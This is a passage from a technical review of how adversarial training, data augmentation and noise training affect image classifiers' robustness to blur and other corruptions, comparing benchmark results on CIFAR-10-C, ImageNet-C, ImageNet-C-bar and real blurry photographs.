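Their own method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), changes what counts as a small perturbation. LPIPS measures the difference between two images by comparing the signals they produce inside a neural network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. Finding the worst image within an LPIPS limit is slow, so RLAT perturbs the internal signals directly, layer by layer, without requiring that a real image could produce them. Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with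 0.8 for ordinary training and 9.4 for an earlier LPIPS method. RLAT reached 80.4% accuracy on glass blur, three points above the best all-round $\ell_2$ network, and was level with it on the other three blurs.

### Losses on ImageNet

On full-size photographs the results are the opposite. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reports errors for a ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) tested another adversarially trained ResNet-50. The two papers' figures for the ordinary network agree after rounding, so the table lists it once.

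| Images | Ordinary ResNet-50, error | Adversarially trained, Hendrycks and colleagues | Adversarially trained, Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 24% | 46% | 40% |
| Defocus | 61% | 80% | 79% |
| Glass | 73% | 71% | 69% |
| Motion | 61% | 72% | 70% |
| Zoom | 64% | 71% | 69% |

The two adversarially trained networks differ in accuracy on unaltered images, but adversarial training affects their performance on blur in the same order: much worse on defocus, somewhat worse on motion and zoom, and slightly better on glass. The first network also did worse on photographs that were already blurred when taken. Rusak and colleagues found that in a larger network, ResNet-152, even glass blur did not improve, with error going from 67% to 68%. Accuracy on fog fell sharply in both of their networks, from 46% to 6% in the smaller one and from 49% to 5% in the larger.

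JPEG compression, which affects only the ImageNet-C files, is unlikely to explain why the results differ from those on CIFAR-10-C. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the benchmark's JPEG corruption raises the error of the two adversarially trained ResNet-50s by only 3 or 4 percentage points over their clean error, compared with about 23 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The file format should therefore have hurt the adversarially trained models less.

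### Lost accuracy, perturbation size and image size

Some of the errors on blurred images would occur even without blur. The network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested misclassifies almost half of all sharp photographs, and it is unlikely to recognise blurred versions of those. One way to allow for this is to measure the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps, as Laugros and colleagues did. The shares below follow from the published figures.

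| Blur | Ordinary | Adversarially trained, Hendrycks and colleagues | Adversarially trained, Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 51% | 37% | 35% |
| Glass | 35% | 54% | 51% |
| Motion | 51% | 52% | 50% |
| Zoom | 47% | 54% | 52% |

By this measure, adversarial training increases errors on motion and zoom blur because it lowers accuracy on clean images. It makes the network more robust to glass blur, but the loss of clean accuracy almost cancels that gain. For defocus blur, it makes the network more sensitive to the blur as well as less accurate overall. Whatever the cause of the errors, the adversarially trained network still classifies fewer motion-blurred photographs correctly than the ordinary one.

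Kireev and colleagues favour perturbation size as the explanation, and on small images they are clearly right that adjusting it can turn a loss into a gain. Their test on larger images is less encouraging. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, which has 224-pixel photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, and retuned the perturbation limits.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, corrupted |
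|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 86.5% | 48.8% |

A well-chosen limit avoids the harm but brings a gain of only about one point on ImageNet-100, compared with nine on CIFAR-10-C. Clean accuracy barely changed, so it can't explain the small gain. Too narrow a range of limits can't explain it either, because Kireev and colleagues widened the range whenever the best value for adversarial training lay at its edge. They publish figures for each blur only for CIFAR-10-C, so accuracy on glass blur may have risen on ImageNet-100 while accuracy on another corruption fell.

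Image size, or something correlated with it, is therefore the most likely reason for the conflict. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in their 2018 draft that results on 32-pixel images do not predict results on larger ones. This may be because the small defocus disks in CIFAR-10-C mainly affect the finest detail, while the much larger ones in ImageNet-C also destroy coarser detail. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise makes a network less sensitive to fine patterns and more sensitive to broad ones. If adversarial training has the same effect, it should help when a blur alters only the finest detail and hurt when a corruption also alters coarser detail.

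This account is consistent with glass blur being an exception, since on ImageNet-C it shifts pixels by only a few places and leaves false fine patterns. It also fits the collapse in accuracy on fog and contrast, which change brightness over broad areas. But ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in other ways, including the number of categories, so a proper test would apply blurs of the same width in pixels to the same photographs at several sizes.

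### Adversarial logit pairing

Hendrycks and Dietterich found early evidence that a defence against adversarial examples can also help with image corruptions. Adversarial logit pairing made a network more robust on the 64-pixel version of ImageNet-C. The method trains on each image together with an adversarially perturbed copy, and penalises the network for producing different logits for the two. Logits are the scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities.

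According to Rusak and colleagues, later work found that adversarial logit pairing does not make networks more robust to adversarial perturbations. The improvement on corruptions may well be real, but if that finding is correct, the improvement is not evidence that adversarial robustness carries over to corruptions.

Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made errors harder to find, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They recommend treating a defence with suspicion if it does not help with corruptions. That seems sensible for noise, but a method that does well on a corruption benchmark can still leave a network open to attack.

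### Whether training on blur helps against attacks

If weakness to adversarial examples and weakness to image corruptions share a cause, training against corruptions should also help against adversarial examples. Training with noise does help a little. Under a very weak attack, which changed each pixel value by at most a quarter of an intensity level, Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 scored 28.1%, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one.

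For blur, the closest test is by Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*. They start from the fact that people see sharply only near the point they are looking at, and suspect that constant exposure to blurred surroundings makes human vision robust. Their method, R-Blur, imitates this in four steps:

1. It adds Gaussian noise to the image.
2. It makes a colour copy and a greyscale copy.
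3. It blurs both copies with Gaussian kernels that get wider with distance from a chosen fixation point. On a 224-pixel image the width can approach 11 pixels.
4. It merges the copies so that colour fades away from the fixation point.

R-Blur uses random fixation points during training. At test time, another network predicts five places where a person would be likely to look. R-Blur therefore processes the test images too, unlike training augmentation alone.

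Networks with R-Blur were 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate on perturbed images than the same networks without it. Adversarial training protected better against attacks, but R-Blur was up to 7 points more accurate on average on ordinary corruptions. Shah and Raj take this as a sign that R-Blur's robustness generalises more widely.

It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from blur, because R-Blur also removes colour and adds noise, which helps against attacks by itself. Shah and Raj examined the method's components and found that blurring and removing colour both contributed. But R-Blur's blur varies across the image and is combined with the other changes, so this result is weak evidence that training on the uniform blurs of ImageNet-C would have the same benefit.

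### Worst-case blur and guarantees

An attacker could also choose the most harmful blur within some range, or it could occur by chance. Worst-case accuracy under blur is the share of photographs that a classifier gets right at every permitted setting, and it can be far below average accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of photographs correctly at each of ten angles of motion blur. If it fails on the same photographs every time, its worst-case accuracy is also 70%. If it fails on different photographs at different angles, its worst-case accuracy could be zero. ImageNet-C draws one random angle per photograph, so it can't distinguish these cases. With only ten angles, a tester can try them all, although this doesn't establish the classifier's accuracy at the angles in between.

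A certificate goes further and proves that no change within a stated limit alters the classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing, a common way to obtain one, has the classifier vote on many noisy copies of an image. If a share $p$ of the votes, above one half, goes to one label, then no perturbation shorter than

$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome. This is the flat-boundary formula again, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote. In practice the tester estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error. Shah and Raj report that R-Blur networks come close to ordinary randomised smoothing on such certificates, and sometimes do better.

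These certificates cover blur only if the blurred image lies within the limit. With $s = 0.1$ and 99% of the votes, the limit is 0.23, but the mildest defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C moves an average image by 0.43. Raising $s$ to 0.5 extends the limit to 1.16, which would cover average defocus blur at severities 1 and 2 (0.43 and 1.06) but no level of glass, motion or zoom blur. Noise that strong also makes a 99% vote much harder to reach. The limit does not grow with image size, because it depends only on $s$ and $p$, but a blur that changes each pixel value by the same amount on average moves a 224×224 image seven times as far as a 32×32 one.

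A certificate can instead set its limit in terms of the blur. In transformation-specific smoothing, the classifier votes on copies with random amounts of blur. This works neatly for Gaussian blur because two such blurs in a row equal a single one whose variance ($\sigma^2$) is the sum of theirs. Suppose the variances in the vote follow an exponential distribution with mean $v$, and the correct label wins a share $p$ of the votes on the sharp photograph. If someone first blurs the photograph with variance $t$, the vote loses all copies with less blur than that, and each remaining copy counts $e^{t/v}$ times as much. Wrong votes made up $1-p$ of the total, so they can now make up at most $(1-p)\,e^{t/v}$. The correct label keeps its majority as long as

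$$t < v\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

With $v = 4$ and $p$ = 99%, the guarantee holds for variances up to about 15.6, or a $\sigma$ of just under 4 pixels. That covers the first three severities of Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C, but not quite the fourth.

The proof does not extend to the benchmark's other blurs as they stand. Two defocus disks applied in a row do not make a larger disk, two motion blurs at different angles do not make a straight streak, and repeated zoom or glass blur does not match a single stronger setting. Rounding pixel values or saving the image as a JPEG also means the variances no longer add exactly. And to win 99% of the votes, a classifier has to recognise strongly blurred photographs, which usually means training it on that blur. Such a certificate therefore gives a firm guarantee only for a blur its designers planned for.

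## Whether training on altered images gives general robustness

Training on altered images may protect only against the kinds of damage its designers planned for. It clearly lowers errors on the blurs in ImageNet-C, even when the training images contain no deliberate blur, but researchers disagree about why. Some think a network trained on very varied alterations learns to ignore low-level damage of any kind. Others think it improves mainly on corruptions that resemble something in its training images.

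Training on altered images could improve a classifier's ImageNet-C score either by making it robust in general or by helping only with corruptions similar to those alterations. Accuracy on corruptions that resemble nothing in training should also improve if the robustness is general, but should improve little or not at all if it depends on similarity.

### Training on one blur and testing on another

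Vasiljevic and colleagues used three kinds of blur kernel:

- a disk with a radius of 2 to 8 pixels, for defocus
- a straight line one pixel wide and 4 or 8 pixels long, for a subject moving steadily
- a random curved path on a 17-pixel grid, for camera shake

They resized each photograph to 384 pixels on its shorter side before blurring it, so that a blur kernel had the same relative effect on every picture. They then trained VGG-16 for three more passes through the training set with different mixes of blur. The table shows top-5 accuracy.

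| Test images | Original network | Sharp and defocus (radii 2–8) | Defocus of radius 8 only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5% | 89.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal line, length 8 | 83.3% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

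Training on camera shake recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to strong defocus and raised accuracy on horizontal motion blur by five points. Training on defocus slightly reduced accuracy on horizontal motion blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute this to defocus weakening fine detail equally in all directions, while horizontal motion weakens it in only one. Camera shake probably carries over better because its curved path contains short stretches in many directions.

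The network trained only on strong defocus did best on that blur and failed on nearly everything else, including sharp photographs.

Vasiljevic and colleagues also compared the network's internal signals for sharp and blurred versions of the same photograph. In the original network, the signals differed at every layer they checked. After training on sharp and defocused images, the signals still differed in the early layers but became similar in the last ones. The network had learned to extract the same high-level features from both versions, as the generality view predicts. However, the results for the horizontal line show that this ability did not extend to every blur.

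### Training on every corruption but one

Training on a wider mix of corruptions improved accuracy on unseen ones only slightly in Mu and Gilmer's (2019) tests on *MNIST-C*, a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits. They gave a small network further training on 30 corruptions, tested it on a 31st, and repeated this for each corruption in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose from 90.4% to 91.7%, compared with 98.0% when the training included all 31.

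| Test corruption | Trained on clean digits | Trained on the 30 others | Trained on all 31 | Trained on this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 94.0% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 94.7% | 97.6% | 99.3% |
| Shifted digit | 56.3% | 87.4% | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

When motion blur was held out, the training mix still contained glass, zoom, defocus and Gaussian blur, but the gain on motion blur was only about a fifth of the gain from training on motion blur itself. When glass blur was held out, the gain on glass blur was nearly half of that from training on it directly.

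The average gain was small, but results varied widely between alterations. Accuracy rose by 31 points on shifted digits but fell by 16 points on digits crossed by a stripe of inverted pixels. The mix contained alterations similar to shifting, such as rotating, shearing and rescaling. This pattern fits the similarity view better than a small, even gain would.

MNIST-C is weak evidence about photographs because its digits are nearly black and white. The training corruptions also had fixed strengths, which made them easy to memorise.

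### How AugMix and DeepAugment work

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed *AugMix* to prevent this kind of memorisation by giving the network a new random alteration each time. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It makes three copies and applies a random chain of one to three simple operations to each. The operations include rotating the image, shifting it, and reducing the number of brightness levels (posterising).
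2. It averages the three results with random weights.
3. It blends the average with the original image in a random proportion.

If $T_i$ is the $i$-th chain, $w_i$ its weight and $m$ the share of the original image, the result is

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,T_i(x)$$

The program makes two such versions of each image and adds a consistency loss, a penalty for giving the three images different probabilities. If $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's lists of probabilities for the original and the two mixed versions, and $M$ is their average, the penalty is proportional to

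$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero when all three lists agree.

To follow the benchmark's rule, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out blur, noise and other operations that overlap with ImageNet-C corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone lowered a WideResNet's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Averaging several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it further to 11.2%.

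DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, distorts training photographs using two neural networks that take an image and return an image. One was built to enlarge pictures and the other to compress them. DeepAugment randomly alters the networks, for example by reversing the sign of some weights, setting others to zero, or flipping internal signals. It then passes the photographs through them and saves the results. The classifier trains on these distorted images together with the originals.

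The table shows ResNet-50's corruption errors with each method.

| Training | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | mCE | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75 | 89 | 78 | 80 | 76.7 | 23.9% |
| AugMix | 64 | 79 | 59 | 64 | 65.3 | 22.5% |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 73 | 65 | 76 | 60.4 | 23.3% |
| Both | 50 | 64 | 50 | 61 | 53.6 | 24.2% |

Training ResNet-50 with both AugMix and DeepAugment cut its plain error rate from 73% to 53% on glass blur and from 61% to 39% on motion blur, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. The gains varied by method and type of blur. AugMix helped most with motion and zoom blur, while DeepAugment helped more with defocus and glass blur and hardly at all with zoom.

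### Overlaid copies that look like motion blur

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) attribute this unevenness to how closely the training augmentations resemble the test corruptions. AugMix contains no blur, but it averages displaced copies of an image, and the result can look blurred. For example, averaging a black row that has one white pixel with copies shifted by one and two pixels gives a streak three pixels long, the same as a straight motion blur of that length would produce.

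They tested this by training several networks on CIFAR-10 images. They used one type of operation for each network and overlaid the altered copies as in AugMix. On motion-blurred test images, the networks trained with geometric operations, such as shifts, clearly beat a network trained on unaltered images. Those trained with colour changes did no better than that baseline. Rusak and colleagues noticed another such resemblance, between AugMix's posterised images and the benchmark's JPEG corruption.

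Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues' results on full-size photographs support the same conclusion. They trained one ResNet-50 with AugMix and another with the same operations applied in single chains, without overlaying images. Their ordinary network comes from a separate training run and does somewhat worse than the usual baseline.

| Training | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
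| Ordinary | 82 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 79 |
| Same operations, single chains | 80 | 86 | 82 | 81 | 75 |
| AugMix | 70 | 80 | 66 | 66 | 58 |

The operations alone barely changed robustness to motion and zoom blur. Of the 15 corruptions, AugMix's advantage over single chains was greatest on contrast (17 points), motion blur (16) and zoom blur (15). Overlaying should help most with these corruptions, because averaging misaligned copies smears an image and flattens its contrast. But AugMix also adds the consistency loss, so overlaying may not explain the whole advantage.

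AugMix also made predictions more stable on the motion blur sequences of ImageNet-P, where the flip rate fell from 62 to 30, the largest drop among the ten kinds of gradual change.

### Measuring resemblance

To test the similarity view on more than one example, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure how closely a set of training alterations resembles a corruption. They used a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and recorded the signals $\hat f(x)$ in its last hidden layer. An alteration $t$, whether from training or from the benchmark, is represented by the average change it causes in those signals:

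$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance between a training method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average position to the closest of many alterations $A$ drawn from the training method:

$$d = \min_{a\in A}\ \big\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

The minimal sample distance uses the closest alteration instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. A network trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise had a low error on impulse noise unless almost none of its training images contained that noise.

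AugMix uses nine basic operations, which can form 512 subsets. Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each subset and compared its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the minimal sample distance. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if a closer match always meant a lower error, was 0.86 for motion blur, 0.83 for defocus blur, 0.77 for zoom blur and 0.69 for glass blur. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and weakest for brightness, at 0.27.

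The correlations alone don't settle the dispute, because a larger subset of operations is more varied and also has more chances to produce a close match, which makes distance and diversity hard to separate. Mintun and colleagues report two results that separate them better. Including horizontal shifts brought a training method closer to motion blur, with little effect on its distance to impulse noise. Solarising, which inserts bright pixels, brought it closer to impulse noise but had little effect on its distance to motion blur.

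In the other experiment, they drew 100,000 AugMix alterations, ranked them by their distance to the benchmark's corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets. Training on about 100 of the closest alterations was enough to beat the full method by roughly one percentage point, while networks trained on the most distant ones did about five points worse. Resemblance to the benchmark's corruptions therefore matters even when the number of alterations is the same.

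The same experiment gives some support to the generality view. Without its consistency loss, AugMix has an error of about 13% on CIFAR-10-C, so a five-point increase would bring the error to about 18%, compared with 27% for an ordinary network. By this rough calculation, training on even the least similar alterations kept more than half of the benefit.

### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. They kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C by their measure and chose strengths that made the new set about as hard for an ordinary network as the old one. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The resulting set, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), includes checkerboards,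 sparkles, concentric waves and the distortion of an image seen through rippling water.

The table shows the average error of ResNet-50 on both sets and how much each training method improved on the ordinary network. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square part of each image, and stylised training uses repainted photographs. ANT is the learned noise training that Rusak and colleagues developed.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Improvement, ImageNet-C | Improvement, ImageNet-C̄ |
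|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method improved less on the new set, ImageNet-C̄, than on ImageNet-C, and the ranking changed. Patch Gaussian matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but came last of the seven methods on ImageNet-C̄, where it kept only an eighth of its gain. That put it behind AutoAugment, which had been the weakest on ImageNet-C. AugMix and DeepAugment each kept more than half of their gains, as did the two combined.

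The new set isn't harder for all robust networks. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to their design or to extra training data. Two did about three points better on the new set, one did two points better, one was unchanged, and one did one point worse.

These results count against strong versions of both views. A method's ImageNet-C score can greatly overstate how well it handles other corruptions, but the broadest methods do help with corruptions chosen to differ from ImageNet-C's. The benefit varies widely by corruption. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 31 points on one wave pattern but by only about 2 on inverse sparkles. Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would perform almost the same as the ordinary network if two of the ten corruptions were removed.

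Laugros and colleagues found similarly uneven results with their two non-overlapping corruptions. DeepAugment raised ResNet-50's corruption error from 53 to 60 on painted-over borders and from 63 to 72 on hidden squares, while AugMix lowered the error on borders to 50 and left the error on hidden squares at 63.

ImageNet-C̄ contains no blur, but the version for CIFAR-10 includes circular motion blur. An ordinary network misclassified 11.8% of those images, one trained with Patch Gaussian 12.8%, and one trained with AugMix only 5.9%. Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions for their distance from the old benchmark, not from the training methods, so AugMix's lower error may not show general robustness. AugMix averages rotated copies of an image, which probably gives a smear much like circular motion blur.

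### What noise training does for blur

Noise looks nothing like defocus, so training on noise is a useful check on the similarity view. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise on half of the images. They also developed adversarial noise training (ANT), in which the noise itself adapts to the network:

1. A small generator network turns random numbers into noise of a fixed total strength. It learns to produce the kind of noise that causes the most errors.
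2. The classifier trains on a mixture of 50% clean images, 30% with the generator's current noise and 20% with noise from its earlier versions.
3. The two take turns learning, and a fresh generator regularly replaces the old one so that the search doesn't get stuck.

The generator never receives the photograph, so, unlike an adversarial attack, it can't tailor a perturbation to a particular image. One version makes the noise independent from pixel to pixel, while the other lets it vary together in neighbouring pixels within a 3×3 square. The table gives corruption errors.

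| Training | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75 | 89 | 78 | 80 | 77 |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 75 | 90 | 78 | 78 | 71 |
| Gaussian noise, the benchmark's five strengths | 69 | 81 | 76 | 79 | 65 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 65 | 75 | 72 | 74 | 64 |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 65 | 77 | 72 | 75 | 62 |
| Learned noise, 3×3 squares | 68 | 78 | 73 | 77 | 63 |
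| AugMix | 64 | 79 | 59 | 64 | 65 |

Training with plain Gaussian noise at the right strength improved robustness to every type of blur. Learning the noise lowered the average error over all corruptions but gave no further improvement on blur. Both methods remained well behind AugMix on motion and zoom blur, which Rusak and colleagues name as weak points of their method.

Glass blur improved most, by 14 points with plain noise. The similarity view can explain that gain, because glass blur scatters pixels at random. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur behaves more like a noise than a blur for several training methods, and gave Patch Gaussian on CIFAR-10 as an example. But on ImageNet-C, noise in patches left the glass blur score unchanged, so resemblance to noise isn't enough to produce a gain.

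The 10-point gain on defocus is harder to explain by resemblance. It fits better with Yin and colleagues' sensitivity maps, which showed that noise training made a network less sensitive to fine patterns. Strong noise hides fine detail, so a network has to learn to classify images without it, and defocus removes much of the same detail. The best strength for training was σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, stronger than any Gaussian noise in the benchmark (0.38 at most). Training at the benchmark's weaker strengths helped less with every blur. Training on one alteration can therefore help with another that looks different if both make the same features unusable.

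As on CIFAR-10-C, results also depend on how noise is added during training. Ford and colleagues trained an InceptionV3 from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image. On the released files, its accuracy rose by only 2 points on defocus blur and did not improve on motion blur. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained InceptionV3 and added noise of a single strength (σ = 0.4) to half of the images, which raised accuracy by 10 points on defocus blur and 7 on motion blur. When robustness to one corruption does not carry over to another, the training procedure may therefore be at fault.

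### Broader augmentation as a reply

Supporters of augmentation can accept much of this evidence and answer that the training alterations should be broader still. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) make that case with *PRIME*, which replaces AugMix's hand-picked operations with three random families:

- filters, which replace each pixel with a randomly weighted sum of its neighbours, added to the original pixel
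- smooth warps, which bend the image by random amounts
- colour changes, which map each brightness value to a new one along a random curve

PRIME draws each alteration from the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most varied one possible within limits on strength and smoothness. It then chains and averages the results as AugMix does. PRIME lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 57.5, compared with 65.3 for AugMix and 60.4 for DeepAugment. Combined with DeepAugment, it reached 51.3. Clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.0% on ImageNet but fell from 88.0% to 85.9% on a 100-category subset.

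Modas and colleagues take PRIME's improvement over AugMix as a sign that their alterations cover more of the space of possible corruptions. This fits the similarity view, since broader coverage is more likely to come close to any given corruption. PRIME's filters also work like a blur kernel, but with random weights instead of smooth positive ones. Modas and colleagues left out added noise because most benchmarks forbid it in training, but a random filter can resemble a blur without breaking any such rule. PRIME's score is therefore better evidence that breadth is useful than that a network can cope with blurs unlike its training images.

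Mintun and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They found that adding many alterations unlike the test corruption does little harm as long as a similar one is also present, and they consider broad augmentation promising. But they object to how it is tested. They compare the training alterations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set with only 15 examples, and normal practice would require a separate validation set. The four spare corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C make a poor validation set because they resemble the 15 in the test.

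Some later work has adopted the wider test. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) evaluates its method on both the original and the dissimilar corruptions, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness. That is true of averages on the original benchmarks, but not of every corruption, as the losses on painted borders and hidden squares show.

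Results for separate corruptions are more informative than the average. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) reports ResNet-50's error for each corruption, starting from the same baseline figures as the earlier work, so readers can check whether a lower mCE comes from the blurs or from something else. *MoireDB* (2025) compares methods that mix training photographs with abstract pictures, and finds that the best pictures depend on the corruption. On CIFAR-100-C, pictures of moiré patterns (the fringes that appear when fine grids overlap) worked best against snow, frost, elastic distortion and pixelation. Images generated to show what individual units in a neural network respond to worked best against every kind of noise.

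## Whether synthetic blur stands in for real blur

ImageNet-C applies one blur, at one setting, to a whole photograph. Blur in real photographs is rarely that uniform. In a picture taken from a moving train, the fence beside the track is blurred while the hills stay sharp. If the camera is still and a cyclist rides past, only the cyclist is blurred. A hand-held camera also wobbles along a curve, whereas the benchmark's motion blur follows a straight line. A classifier could therefore do well on ImageNet-C's blurs and badly on photographs that were blurred when taken, or the reverse.

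In the most direct test so far, networks ranked in almost the same order on synthetic blur as on real blur, but their error rates on synthetic blur did not predict their error rates on real blur well. This suggests that synthetic blur may be good enough for choosing between two classifiers, which only requires knowing which one does better on real blur. It is less useful for deciding whether a classifier is reliable enough for a particular camera, because that requires knowing its actual error rate.

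### Photographs that were already blurred

Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet categories together with the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories, a set they call Real Blurry Images. The table shows the error rates of ten networks. "Synthetic blur" is the average error on ImageNet-C's defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur. Every network except the last is a version of ResNet-50.

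| Network | Clean error | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Ten times more training images | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| Self-attention layers (CBAM) | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise in training | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Stylised training | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
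| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

The rankings on synthetic and real blur are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Of the 45 pairs of networks, 41 are in the same order in both rankings, one ties on synthetic blur, and three switch places. In those three pairs, the networks differ by at most 0.2 points on the real photographs, or two photographs out of 1,000, so the reversals could easily be chance.

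Hendrycks and colleagues appear to have misprinted ResNet-152's error rates on the four blurs. They list 67, 81, 66 and 74, which average 72, but print an average of 58. The same four numbers appear in another table as the model's corruption errors. Multiplying them by AlexNet's error rates gives about 55%, 67%, 52% and 59%, which average 58%. The printed average therefore seems to be right, and it is the only figure from that row used in the ranking above.

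### Why a correct ranking can still mislead

Networks differ much more in their error on synthetic blur than on real blur. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together cut ResNet-50's error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blurry photographs. In a line fitted to the nine networks without adversarial training, each additional point of error on synthetic blur corresponds to about a third of a point on real blur.

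ResNet-50's error rate is about 6 percentage points higher on synthetic blur than on the real blurry photographs, while the error rate of the network trained with both methods is about 7 points lower. The network trained with both methods classifies most of the synthetically blurred images correctly but gets most of the real photographs wrong.

The larger network and the one trained on more images kept almost two thirds of their gains on synthetic blur when tested on real blur, while AugMix, DeepAugment and their combination kept between 35% and 45%. This pattern is only suggestive, because with 1,000 photographs each gain is uncertain by a few points. It does fit Mintun and colleagues' view that AugMix benefits from resembling the benchmark's blurs, since such a gain should shrink when the blur has a different shape.

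Glass blur is the least convincing stand-in for real blur. Across the nine networks with usable figures, the correlation between the ranking on synthetic blur and the ranking on real blur is 0.97 for motion blur, 0.95 for defocus, 0.91 for zoom and 0.84 for glass. Nine networks are too few to separate the first three, but the glass blur ranking contains one serious error. It puts the adversarially trained network slightly ahead of the ordinary ResNet-50 (71% error against 73%), although that network was 13 points worse on real photographs. The benefit that adversarial training gives on glass blur therefore seems to be specific to that corruption.

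Real Blurry Images has no sharp versions of its photographs, so it can't show how many errors come from blur and how many from awkward angles or small subjects. The published results also don't separate camera shake from missed focus or a moving subject. There is no reason to expect the blur to be as strong, on average, as ImageNet-C's. Differences in blur strength or in the difficulty of the photographs could account for some of the shrinkage.

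Even so, the test shows that training on altered images can help with real blur. The network trained with both methods has almost the same error on clean images as the ordinary network (24.2% against 23.9%), so better general accuracy can't explain its 7-point advantage.

### Blur that depends on distance

When a camera moves sideways by a distance $t$ while the shutter is open, a point at distance $Z$ leaves a streak of length

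$$s = \frac{f\,t}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f$ = 200 and a movement of one centimetre, an object half a metre away smears over 4 pixels and one 5 metres away over 0.4. No single blur kernel can produce both. If the camera only turns, however, near and far points smear alike, so uniform blur is a reasonable approximation for some kinds of camera shake.

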